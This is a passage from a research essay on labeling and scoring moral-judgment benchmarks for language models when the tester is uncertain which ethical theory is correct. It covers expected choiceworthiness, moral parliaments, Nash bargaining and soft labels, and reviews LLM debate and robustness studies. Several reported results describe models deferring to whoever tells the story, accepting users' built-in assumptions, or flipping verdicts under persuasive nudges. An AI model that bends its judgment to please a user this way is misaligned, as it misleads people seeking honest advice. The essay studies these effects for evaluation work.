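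The disagreement point does matter, and it is hard to choose because nothing in particular happens when moral theories fail to agree. A union and an employer, by contrast, face a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three options for the disagreement point, which are giving each theory its worst available score, holding a lottery weighted by credence, and doing nothing.

When there are two options and the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, the formula always gives a lottery weighted by credence. In the captain's case, the label would be "relevant" with probability 0.60. An answer key can't contain a lottery, but the tester could publish 0.60 as a soft label.

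The formula is as sensitive to bundling as the parliament is. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories that disagree about both choices and about which choice matters more. If she treats the choices separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one, she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, because this combination scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both theories. They count this against the approach, since people can't consider all their choices at once and there is no privileged way of dividing them up. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of MEC is better.

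Still, the labels in a test set are far easier to bundle than the decisions in a life. If a theory's score for a package is the sum of its scores for the individual labels, nobody has to compare 10^301 packages. At the Nash solution, each theory has a weight of pᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ), which is its credence divided by its gain from the agreement. Each item gets the label with the higher weighted total, though an exact tie may call for a lottery. In the trade between the captain and child items, each side gains 4, so the weights are 0.40 / 4 = 0.10 for the utilitarians and 0.60 / 4 = 0.15 for the others. For kinship, "relevant" wins by 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 to 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. For distance, "irrelevant" wins by 0.40 to 0.15.

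This is MEC with an exchange rate calculated from the test set. The rate stays fixed across items, as Hänni and Popper's theorem requires, but it changes when the tester adds items, just as variance normalization changes with the reference set. The tester also needs each theory's scores for every label, so the method loses much of the simplicity that made voting attractive.

### Dividing the items in proportion

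Another approach starts from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should split the money. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) calls this Proportionality, the principle that a theory with x% of one's credence should direct x% of one's resources. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd) gives the example of a banker with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favors global health charities and 0.4 in one that favors future generations. Under MFT and MFO, the banker should give everything to global health. The same is true under MEC if, on each theory, a dollar given to its favored cause is worth five times as much as a dollar given to the other.

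The Nash formula gives a 60–40 split if every extra dollar is worth the same to the theory that favors it. But if the health theory's score is the square root of its share, and the disagreement point is a lottery for the whole sum, its delegates would accept as little as 36% to avoid the lottery, since √0.36 = 0.6. The formula then gives them about 50%. Lloyd objects to giving bargainers a smaller share for being more averse to risk.

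A tester could treat the items as the resource and divide them among the delegates. If utilitarianism disagrees with the other two theories on 100 items, the utilitarian delegates would label 40 of them and the other delegates 60. The expected number of correct labels is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52, compared with 60 if the majority labels them all. Proportional division gives each theory a fair share of the test but adds eight expected mistakes.

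Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that Proportionality cannot be applied when the options are indivisible, such as pushing or not pushing a man in front of a trolley. It can also be disastrous. In one of their cases, 10 giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries are in another, and you have equal credence in a theory that favors saving the giraffes and one that favors saving the canaries. Proportionality recommends using half the bricks on each shaft, which kills all the animals, the worst result on both theories.

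Labels can also combine badly. If utilitarian delegates label the stranger–niece and niece–daughter pairs irrelevant, while the others label the stranger–daughter pair relevant, the combined labels contain the same contradiction that MFO can produce. To solve the mineshafts problem, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine representatives who adjust their recommendations to what the others will do, and they develop this idea into their own bargaining theory. Using this remedy for labeling would require giving the representatives connected items together.

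### Language models as delegates

Nobody can hold a thousand debates by hand, but language models might be able to play the delegates. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes an AI that simulates a parliament with, for example, 40% utilitarian, 30% Kantian and 30% virtue-ethical delegates, but warns that this would not guarantee beneficial behavior.

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) gives a detailed design for such a system. Each delegate consists of three models: one writes an answer in line with the delegate's theory, one revises the other delegates' answers, and one scores answers from 0 to 1. After every answer has passed through all the delegates, the answer with the highest credence-weighted score wins. Choosing the winner this way resembles MEC more than a vote, and it assumes that a score of 0.7 means the same under each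 theory.

The team tested only the scoring; no delegates revised one another's answers or bargained. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples with human scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then had them score 20 new answers. The total squared errors were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78. When the same chatbots received no examples and gave one score for all three theories, the errors were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. The design of the comparison favors the parliament, because a single number can't match three different targets and the baseline had no examples to learn from.

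The examples also show that the label depends heavily on the people who instruct the delegates. For the answer that we should put family before strangers, the human scores were 0.1 for utilitarianism, 0.9 for virtue ethics and only 0.4 for deontology. A deontological delegate trained on these scores might well side with the utilitarians about the captain's daughter, and "irrelevant" would then win by 75 to 25.

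Other projects have built related components. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses one model built on deontological principles and another on utilitarian ones. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), a model that consults documents on an ethical framework negotiates over several rounds with a model that has no such guidance. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains models on 25 pairs of opposed personas, and another model judges whether the two sides have explicitly agreed on one plan. Some personas care only about speed or saving money, so they are poor stand-ins for moral theories.

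One reason for caution is that discussion can shift models' moral judgments. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate the acceptability of breaking a moral norm for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model answered alone and also in groups of two or three copies of itself, which discussed the dilemma for six rounds and then reflected privately. In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to save five, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Discussion did not significantly change ratings in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. All six models became more approving in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three.

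These copies had no assigned theories, and Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that assigned starting positions might weaken or strengthen the effect. But if a duty-based delegate shifts in the same direction during a debate, utilitarianism gets more influence than its 40 votes should give it. Some models in groups also endorsed helping strangers over familiar people when this did more good overall, which is the choice in the captain item.

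The format of the debate also matters. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 contested dilemmas from Reddit. The models debated for up to four rounds, answering simultaneously or taking turns. In simultaneous debates between two models, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas, while the other two revised theirs in 28% to 41%. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist. Debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in immediate agreement nearly 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, but about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did.

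Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that newer models have overtaken these three, so the figures may not carry over. Their result still shows that a tester would have to check whether a theory's influence in a moral parliament depends on its credence, as it should, and not on the speaking order or the stubbornness of the model that plays the delegate. Ouwerx and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Their training scheme rewards a delegate for producing the winning answer only if that answer still scores well enough on the delegate's own theory, so it can't succeed merely by pleasing the others.

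A tester can avoid most of these effects by having each model apply one theory to every item and report how much each label matters under that theory, without seeing the other models' answers. The tester would then calculate the trades with the Nash formula. Debate would be useful mainly for finding compromises that were not among the original options. The tester could rerun such debates with the speaking order reversed and the models assigned to different theories, and discard any label that changed.

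## From weighted judgments to labels and scores

In the captain's case, the tester has a credence of 0.60 that kinship changes the right verdict (0.35 in duty-based ethics plus 0.25 in virtue ethics). The tester can round this number to a yes-or-no answer (a hard label), publish 0.60 itself (a soft label), or leave the item unlabeled.

A hard label requires a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, kinship is labeled "relevant". A more cautious tester might require a credence of at least 0.9 for either answer, in which case the item would get no label, because the credences are only 0.60 and 0.40. A soft label needs no threshold, but the tester needs a way to score a model against a fraction.

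MEC doesn't produce a fraction of this kind, because an expected margin is not a probability. MEC supports only the hard label "irrelevant".

### What a doubtful label is worth

Suppose a label has probability p of being right. A model that answers in line with it is then right with probability p, and a model that does the opposite is right with probability 1 − p. The item separates the two models by

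p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

| Item and label | p | Model that matches the label | Model that does the opposite | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken window, day of the week: irrelevant | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Captain, kinship: relevant (by vote) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Captain, kinship: irrelevant (by MEC) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

An ordinary score gives the first model one point more than the second on every row. That gap overstates the expected difference by a factor of five on the captain item labeled by vote. On the item labeled by MEC, the model that fails is more likely to be right than the model that passes. A score against MEC labels therefore doesn't estimate how often a model is right.

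Doubtful labels also make it hard to tell good models from mediocre ones. Suppose one model is right on 90% of items and another on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. If every label has p = 0.98, the models will match about 88% and 79% of the labels. At p = 0.60, they will match 58% and 56%, and the tester needs about 24 times as many items to tell them apart equally reliably. Even that estimate assumes that the labels' errors are independent.

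In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in medicine. They compared radiologists and AI models on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the answer key. The radiologists scored 0.98 out of 1 at spotting devices such as tubes and pacemakers where the five had agreed, and 0.72 where the five had split three to two. The models scored about 0.76 in both groups, so they looked slightly better than the radiologists on the disputed X-rays. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of certainty, which a moral test could do by grouping items by p.

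Another remedy is to weight each mistake by how clear the case is. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, argue that if annotators split 6–4 on whether a comment is toxic, either answer is defensible, but if they agree 10–0, the other answer is plainly wrong. They divide the total weight of a model's mistakes by the total it would have if it got every item wrong. On a large set of online comments, one simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error rate of only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided the annotators.

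With credences, the natural weight for an item is 2p − 1, where p is the credence in its label, the more probable answer. Consider a test with ten clear items at p = 0.98 and ten doubtful items at p = 0.60. The weights add up to 11.6. A model that misses two of the doubtful items has a weighted error of 0.4 / 11.6, or 3.4%, while one that misses two of the clear items has a weighted error of 16.6%. Both have an ordinary error rate of 10%.

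However, the choice of weight affects how much items count relative to one another. Kang and Mussmann use the logarithm of the ratio of votes, after adding one vote to each side, so a 10–0 item counts about seven times as much as a 6–4 item. If the weight were 2p − 1, with vote shares as probabilities, it would count five times as much. The argument for 2p − 1 is that it measures the expected difference in correct answers, if all correct answers are equally valuable.

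A tester should also publish the best score anyone could expect. *Scruples* (2020), a collection of community judgments on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, estimates how well an ideal classifier could do when the judges are divided. In the twenty-item test, a model that always gave the morally correct answer would match 79% of the labels on average. Without that figure, a company whose model scored 79% might think there was room for improvement.

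### Soft labels and reported confidence

A soft label suits a model that reports a degree of confidence. Suppose the model gives a probability r that kinship changes the right verdict, and the tester penalizes it by the squared distance from the truth, which is 1 or 0. By the tester's credences, the expected penalty is

0.60 × (1 − r)² + 0.40 × r²

This is 0.40 if the model is certain that kinship matters, 0.60 if it is certain that it doesn't, and 0.25 if it answers 0.5. The lowest value, 0.24, is at r = 0.60, so a model does best by reporting the tester's own degree of uncertainty.

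The soft label adds very little when a model gives a single verdict. "Relevant" is 0.40 away from the soft label of 0.60 and "irrelevant" is 0.60 away, so the difference is again 0.20. The tester could get the same result from a hard label with a weight of 2p − 1.

Invariance tests mostly collect single verdicts. A tester could run the model many times and treat the share of runs in which its verdict changes as its confidence, but this would reward random variation over a more accurate, consistent answer. Suppose the soft label gives a 0.6 probability that kinship is relevant. A model that treats kinship as relevant in a random 60% of runs matches the label exactly but is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always treats it as relevant is right with probability 0.60. To use a soft label properly, the tester has to ask the model how likely it is that the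 feature matters, which tests the model's reports rather than its behavior.

Machine learning researchers have mostly developed soft labels to preserve disagreement among annotators. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on the full spread of annotators' answers with classifiers trained on only the majority answer. Training on the spread brought the classifiers' probabilities closer to the annotators' by 32% on average across three datasets, with no significant loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of a single answer.

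That argument doesn't apply to credences. If 60 of 100 people find a message polite, then 60% is a fact about how people perceive it, and a model that outputs 0.60 is correct. A credence of 0.60 that kinship matters describes the tester's uncertainty about a question whose answer, if one of the three theories is correct, is yes or no. An answer of 0.95 may reflect a better understanding of the question than the tester's, but scoring it against the soft label will still penalize it.

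A contest for systems that model disagreement suggests a way to avoid this problem. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) set fifteen teams two tasks on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. Systems predicted the spread of answers in the first task and each annotator's answer in the second. The second task keeps information that a summary loses. For example, four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4, so the average of 1.25 matches none of their answers.

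A moral test could likewise ask the model what utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics each imply about the captain's daughter. The tester could then score each answer against that theory's verdict without needing any credences. But this would measure knowledge of moral theories, and a model might pass and still base its own advice on different grounds.

### Leaving items unlabeled

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces MoralChoice, a survey of language models' moral choices that separates cases that have an answer from those that don't. The survey has 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to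 help her die.

For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios in which one action breaks a rule such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". The team removed duplicates, three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable, and the team dropped the scenarios that a majority found ambiguous. For the other set, in which neither action counts as correct, the team wrote 100 dilemmas by hand, had an older OpenAI model produce 2,000 more in the same style, then read those and discarded some.

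Scherrer and colleagues still found shared preferences among some models on the unlabeled half of their items. Most of the 28 models they tested were undecided between the two actions, as one might expect, but several of the largest favored one by about 80 to 20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 leaned strongly in the same directions. The team suspects that training on human preferences caused this. Without labels, nobody can tell whether these shared preferences are right.

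The division applies to whole dilemmas, whereas a relevance label applies to the feature that changes between two versions of a dilemma. People can disagree deeply about a dilemma and still agree on whether the changed feature matters. No serious theory makes assisted suicide right or wrong depending on which option comes first, so a tester can reverse the options in the mother's case and confidently label the change irrelevant. *Consistency Is Not Validity* used the high-ambiguity scenarios this way. A small model trained to argue well about dilemmas from classic novels reversed its verdict in 6.6% of these scenarios when the order changed, down from 14.3% before the training. Its accuracy on fables with a known moral fell by about three points, so the greater stability was not a sign of better judgment.

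### A robustness filter

MoralChoice relies on three people's sense of what is clear. A tester who has each theory's verdicts and margins can decide which items to leave unlabeled by calculation:

1. Before looking at any labels, state a range for the credences, a list of combining rules and a range for the scales that convert one theory's margins into another's.
2. Work out the item's label for every combination.
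3. Keep the item if the label is always the same, and drop it otherwise.

The second step only requires checking the verdict at each combination of the end points of the credence and scale factor ranges. Under MEC, the expected margin changes linearly with the utilitarian credence and with the scale factor, so a verdict that is the same at all of these combinations is the same everywhere in between.

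In the captain's case, MEC with the original margins changes its label at a utilitarian credence of 1/3, as before, while a vote changes its label at 1/2:

| Credence in utilitarianism | Label by vote | Label by MEC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/3 | Relevant | Relevant |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Above 1/2 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The tester drops the item if the range crosses either point. The tester also drops it if the range crosses neither point but the two rules disagree throughout, as they do from 0.35 to 0.45. Varying the scale makes the filter stricter. If the other theories' margins might be half or double what the table gives, the point at which MEC changes its label can lie anywhere from 0.20 to 0.50. The tester then keeps the item as "relevant" only if the whole range of utilitarian credences is below 0.20.

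The filter tends to remove contested items. The broken window and the day of the week will pass any reasonable filter, but items about kinship, intention or the difference between acting and allowing will often fail, and those are the items on which many people would most like to test a model's judgment. Nobody has a formula for how wide the range of credences should be. If it lets each theory's credence rise to 1, only items that every theory labels the same way can survive, and the credences have almost no effect on the result. If the range is very narrow, nearly everything survives, including labels that a small change in the credences would reverse.

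Testers can partly make up for this loss by building other cases around the same feature. In the four-stranger case, all three theories favor saving the four in both versions, so kinship is irrelevant to the verdict at any credences and testers can keep the item. With one stranger in the first boat, utilitarianism permits either rescue and the other two theories favor the daughter, so both the vote and MEC favor her at any utilitarian credence below 1. Testers can keep that item too, with the label "relevant".

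In the version of the one-stranger item without the daughter, either rescue is acceptable, so a model could correctly choose the second boat both times. The tester should check only that the model chooses the daughter when she is there. Together, the two items detect a model that ignores family completely and one that would let four people drown for a relative. They don't test whether a daughter outweighs two strangers, a question on which the theories conflict.

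Another way to use a range is to keep every item and let the score vary. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, which tested AI systems that named skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had ranked the possible diagnoses for each case. Nobody knew how reliable the dermatologists were, so the team repeated the evaluation over a range of assumed reliabilities. At each level, they drew 1,000 plausible sets of diagnoses and checked how often the top diagnosis stayed the same. At a middling level of reliability, the top diagnosis was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases, and a system's accuracy could differ by up to four percentage points between the best and worst draws.

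A moral tester could likewise compute each model's score under every set of credences, rules and scales in the range. In a test with 80 clear items and 20 like the captain's, a model that gets all the clear items right and treats kinship as irrelevant would score 100% against the MEC labels and 80% against the vote at a utilitarian credence of 0.40. The tester would publish both figures. If one model beats another throughout the range, the tester can say so without settling whether kinship matters or discarding any contested items.

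### Reliability is not credence

Methods for pooling annotators' answers resemble methods for pooling moral theories, since both multiply opinions by weights. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each human judge of an AI system is from the judges' answers alone. The procedure starts with the majority answers and measures how often each judge departs from them. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to judges who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Each item receives a graded credit, such as 0.7. This avoids a weakness of majority voting, where removing one judge can flip the label of an item decided by a single vote and change the ranking of the systems.

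*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Four or five models read summaries of 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit and scored the conduct in each from 0 to 1 for acceptability under utilitarianism, deontology, virtue, justice and common sense. The procedure assumes that the conduct is either acceptable or unacceptable under each theory, and it estimates each model's typical score in both cases and how much its scores vary. Models that separate the two cases clearly and consistently get more weight. The output is a probability that the conduct is acceptable, which a threshold can turn into a hard label.

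To check the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under a plain average, the pooled answer was closer to the fake model's answers than to any real model's, but their procedure was largely unaffected by it. They also tried a pool of four Llama models, whose answers on deontology and utilitarianism barely agreed, and found no solid consensus. They describe their aim as "coherence over correctness", which is a limitation because models that share a mistake will all look reliable.

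This method pools models within each theory and never combines the theories, so it can't replace credences. A tester also shouldn't run it on the theories themselves. On items about kinship, intention and omissions, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics will often give the same answer and utilitarianism a different one. The method would then rate utilitarianism as an unreliable annotator and give it very little weight. But disagreement with two other theories isn't evidence that a theory is false, and a tester with a credence of 0.40 in utilitarianism already knew that the three would disagree.

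Annotators' reliabilities also combine differently from credences in moral theories. If three annotators are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their agreement on a yes-or-no question raises even odds to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.77. Credences are added. If the tester is certain that one of three theories is correct, the three credences sum to 1, so an answer that all three theories support has a probability of 1. An annotator's reliability is a success rate over many items, while a credence is the tester's probability that a theory is correct, and the correct theory is the same for every item in the test.

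A tester can still use both, because they answer different questions. Reliability helps establish what a theory implies, and credence determines how much that implication counts. The figure of 0.60 assumed that the tester knew for certain what each theory says about the captain's daughter. Suppose that a pool of annotators puts the probability that kinship changes the verdict at 0.05 for utilitarianism, 0.80 for duty-based ethics, where the captain's role might forbid favoritism, and 0.70 for virtue ethics. The overall probability is then

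0.40 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.475

With a threshold of 0.5, the hard label changes to "irrelevant", although the tester's credences in the theories are exactly what they were.

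## Whether the labeled items measure what they should

No published benchmark appears to use relevance labels derived from MEC, MFT or a moral parliament. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* raised the possibility of adding choiceworthiness scores to existing benchmarks, and Takeshita and colleagues used MEC to combine models, but neither labeled test items this way. So nobody has checked whether such items would meet the usual standards for a test. Those standards are that the people labeling the items agree, that the score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure, and that the score separates better models from worse ones.

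The closest work is the omission bias benchmark by Lee and colleagues. The team used a panel of five simulated philosophers to choose the scenarios and tagged each one with the pairs of theories that conflicted, such as virtue ethics and care ethics. The benchmark assigns no credences to the theories. The panel identifies contested cases but doesn't resolve them, and the team says it is "not intended to define ground-truth moral answers".

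The available evidence is therefore indirect and comes from other moral tests. But simple arithmetic already reveals a serious problem.

### One mistake repeated on every item

Suppose a test has 100 items like the captain's, each labeled "relevant" with a probability of 0.60 that the label is right. If the errors were independent, about 40 labels would be wrong, and the share of wrong labels would have a standard deviation of

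√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.05

The errors in the labels aren't independent. All 100 labels are right if duty-based ethics or virtue ethics is correct, and all 100 are wrong if utilitarianism is correct. The share of wrong labels is therefore either 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 0.49, and adding items doesn't reduce it. If the errors were independent, the tester could be fairly sure that between 30% and 50% of the labels are wrong.

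Real items would be a little less uniform, because a duty-based theorist might make exceptions in some cases. If ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two of n items, the standard deviation is

√(0.60 × 0.40 × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ))

Even a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.16 for 100 items and 0.15 for 10,000.

This matters most when comparing models. Suppose one model is right on 90% of the kinship items and another on 80%. If the labels are right, the models score 90% and 80%. If the labels are all wrong, they score 10% and 20%, and the worse model ranks first. The tester has a 0.40 chance of ranking them backwards, and a larger test doesn't reduce that chance. Weighting each item by 2p − 1 doesn't help, because every kinship item gets the same weight.

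Mixing kinship with other features, such as intention or the difference between acting and allowing, is not enough, because the other two theories often outvote utilitarianism on all of these, and the labels would still be wrong together. The mix also has to include items on which other theories are outvoted. Virtue ethics is outvoted in the case of the captain's niece. A strict duty-based ethics that forbids all lies is outvoted when an edit determines whether a lie would save someone from a murderer at the door. If each theory is outvoted on a third of the items, exactly a third of the majority labels are wrong whichever theory is correct, and the standard deviation falls to zero.

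As a result, a model that perfectly follows any one of the three theories scores 67%. To score 100%, a model has to side with the majority on every item. If one of the theories is correct, the model that follows it is right on every item, while the model that scores 100% is wrong on a third of them. The mix makes the number of wrong labels predictable, but a higher score no longer means that a model is right about ethics more often.

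### Whether people agree on what a theory implies

Credence-weighted labels also depend on someone correctly working out each theory's verdict. No published study appears to measure how often trained philosophers agree when they independently apply one assigned theory to the same cases. In the closest study, *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, relabeled 100 random items from each of the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue parts of the ETHICS dataset. Their labels differed from the crowdworkers' on 19% of the utilitarian pairs. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarian items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context to answer, and that a reader could answer 18% of the deontology items just by knowing what is physically impossible.

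The 19% measures disagreement between experts and crowdworkers, so it doesn't show how often experts agree with each other. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also argue that the items don't really test the theories. The deontology items are about rules and the virtue items are about character traits, but a utilitarian can care about both. The theories differ in which consideration explains the others, and a test of whether a model can recognize a rule or a trait doesn't cover that difference.

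In *MoReBench*, two experts checked whether models' answers met criteria that somebody else had written. Their agreement was high, at 0.75 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This shows that experts can apply a rubric, but not that two experts who start from the same theory would write the same one.

Agreement among laypeople varies a lot with the question. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) is a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS with about 78,000 examples, each checked by three or four crowdworkers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.61 and 0.78 on the two kinds of deontology item, 0.59 on virtue ethics and only 0.18 on utilitarianism. The utilitarian items ask which of two situations brings more well-being, and Takeshita and Rzepka think the crowdworkers relied on their own ideas of well-being. For example, one pair compares a futon that dries faster in dry air with a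 throat that gets dry.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, annotators agreed most on questions about someone's interests. Three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences of each action written out. Their kappa was 0.92 on what would benefit the person described, and between 0.32 and 0.36 on which action was preferable. This may differ from the Japanese result because the written consequences left less to imagine. If so, stating the facts that affect welfare in both versions of a case would make the utilitarian verdict easier to agree on, as well as keeping models from assuming different facts.

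Language models don't yet look like a safe substitute for human annotators. Yuan and colleagues compared their pooled model judgments with human judgments of 400 cases and found that they matched on 56% under deontology and 61% under utilitarianism. Agreement rose to 68% and 78% on the cases that people found totally moral or totally immoral. The models were older and weaker than current ones, and the human annotators weren't necessarily experts, so either could be wrong where they disagree.

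Mistakes in applying theories matter most for items whose labels seemed certain. Suppose, for illustration, that the tester records each theory's implication wrongly 19% of the time. In the captain's case, the probability that kinship changes the right verdict drops only from 0.60 to 0.40 × 0.19 + 0.60 × 0.81 = 0.56. But if all three theories seem to make a feature irrelevant, the probability that the label is right drops from 1 to 0.81. Adding items averages out these mistakes, unless the experts misread a theory in the same way every time. The risk of such a mistake is small for the most obvious distractors, such as Shaw and colleagues' bad smells, and the two experts who checked the details added to Kilov and colleagues' vignettes almost always agreed.

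### The same answer for different reasons

A model can also match a correct label without relying on what makes it correct. Machidon and colleagues looked for this when they compared people and models on 100 items from each of the five parts of ETHICS, avoiding items that a reader could settle by factual plausibility or by matching words. The three strongest models' verdicts agreed 91% of the time, slightly more often than people's did (88%).

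People and models often gave different reasons, however. When they judged an ordinary act wrong, they also chose which of ten principles it violated. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the average overlap was 0.69 between two of the strongest models, 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. These models chose disrespect more often than people did, and broken promises and dishonesty less often.

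One of their questions is close to a relevance-labeling task. Annotators and models saw a duty and an excuse for not fulfilling it, and had to classify the excuse. Annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the strongest models chose "morally wrong" in 57% of cases. In one example, someone reminded to walk the dog replies that they walked it yesterday. All three annotators called this excuse irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong.

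An invariance test that compares only verdicts would miss this difference. Suppose the driver who claims not to owe the toll because the car is stolen instead claims not to owe it because the car was bought. Both excuses fail, so a model that rejects both passes the item, even if it wrongly treats the theft as relevant to the toll. A test that required reasons could detect that mistake.

It is unclear how much this should worry a tester. The five annotators, who came from a broadly Central European background, often chose different principles from one another, so a model that differs from them isn't necessarily wrong. But two models with the same score can differ in their reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human majority's verdict almost equally often, but the distribution of Gemini's reasons was much less like people's than Claude's was.

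### Stable answers that are no better

An invariance test rewards a model for not changing its answer, and a model can learn to do that without judging any better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* gives the clearest example. The team extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic literary works and used a logic solver to confirm that no action could fulfill both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, a small model, Gemma-4 4B, then wrote eight answers arguing from each of five ethical frameworks. The same model compared its answers in pairs, and training reinforced the ones it judged better argued.

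Besides making its verdicts steadier, the training made the model far more direct, with the share of evasive replies to people seeking advice falling from 25.5% to 6.2%. But other measures didn't improve:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts that flip when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the assumptions built into a user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
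| Choosing the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Four worked examples in the prompt reduced the flips further, to 2.1%, without any training. But the model accepted users' assumptions in 29% of cases, and it classified 32 of 587 easy scenarios as impossible to resolve, up from 5. The stability also did not carry over to other tasks. When the trained model compared two arguments written by people, its choice depended on their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

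The team trained only one small model, with one run for each setup, so larger models might behave differently. Still, the result shows that the score on option-order items, whose "irrelevant" label is about as safe as any available, can rise while moral judgment stays the same or gets slightly worse. A credence-weighted test with many "irrelevant" labels would have this weakness too. If 90 of 100 items have that label, a model that ignores every edit scores 90%. Averaging the pass rates on the two kinds of item gives that model 50%, which describes it more fairly, but only if the tester can find enough items with trustworthy "relevant" labels.

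### Verdicts that change by themselves

Even with perfect labels, random variation can hide differences between models. van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this with 129,156 judgments of edited Reddit dilemmas. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and short additions that might sway a reader, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", flipped 10.8%.

The reported range of verdict changes for unchanged text, 4% to 13%, overstates the noise. It counts a dilemma if any of three runs differed, but each edited version was run only once and compared with the most common of the three original verdicts. A single extra run of the original text would differ from that verdict at only about one third to two thirds of the reported rate. For GPT-4.1, that would be about 1% to 3%, while trivial edits flipped 7.3% of verdicts. So trivial edits probably had a small effect on three of the four models,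 all except DeepSeek V3.

Some of those flips may have been justified. One kind of "trivial" edit removed a sentence, and in a dispute about body image, that sentence gave the narrator's height and weight. Two reviewers checked 100 edited dilemmas and found that all of them preserved the central conflict, but an edit can do that and still change morally relevant details.

Repeated runs reduce the noise. If a model gives one verdict 80% of the time and the opposite verdict 20% of the time, two runs on identical text will differ 32% of the time. Using the majority verdict of five runs for each version reduces this to 11%. Contested items will probably need the most runs. The models' verdicts were least stable when they blamed nobody (54% flipped after an edit) and most stable when they blamed only the other party (9% flipped).

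Repeating a question can't correct for the effect of how it is asked. On unedited dilemmas, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, which sets a model's general behavior, changed 22.5%. When the models didn't have to pick a verdict, 55% changed. Part of the 55% reflects the difficulty of classifying free responses, since two people who sorted a sample of them agreed only 66% of the time. But the share of responses that blamed the narrator alone also fell from 38% to 9%. A test that requires a verdict may therefore measure judgments that a model would rarely volunteer to a user who asks for advice.

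### One score or one for each theory

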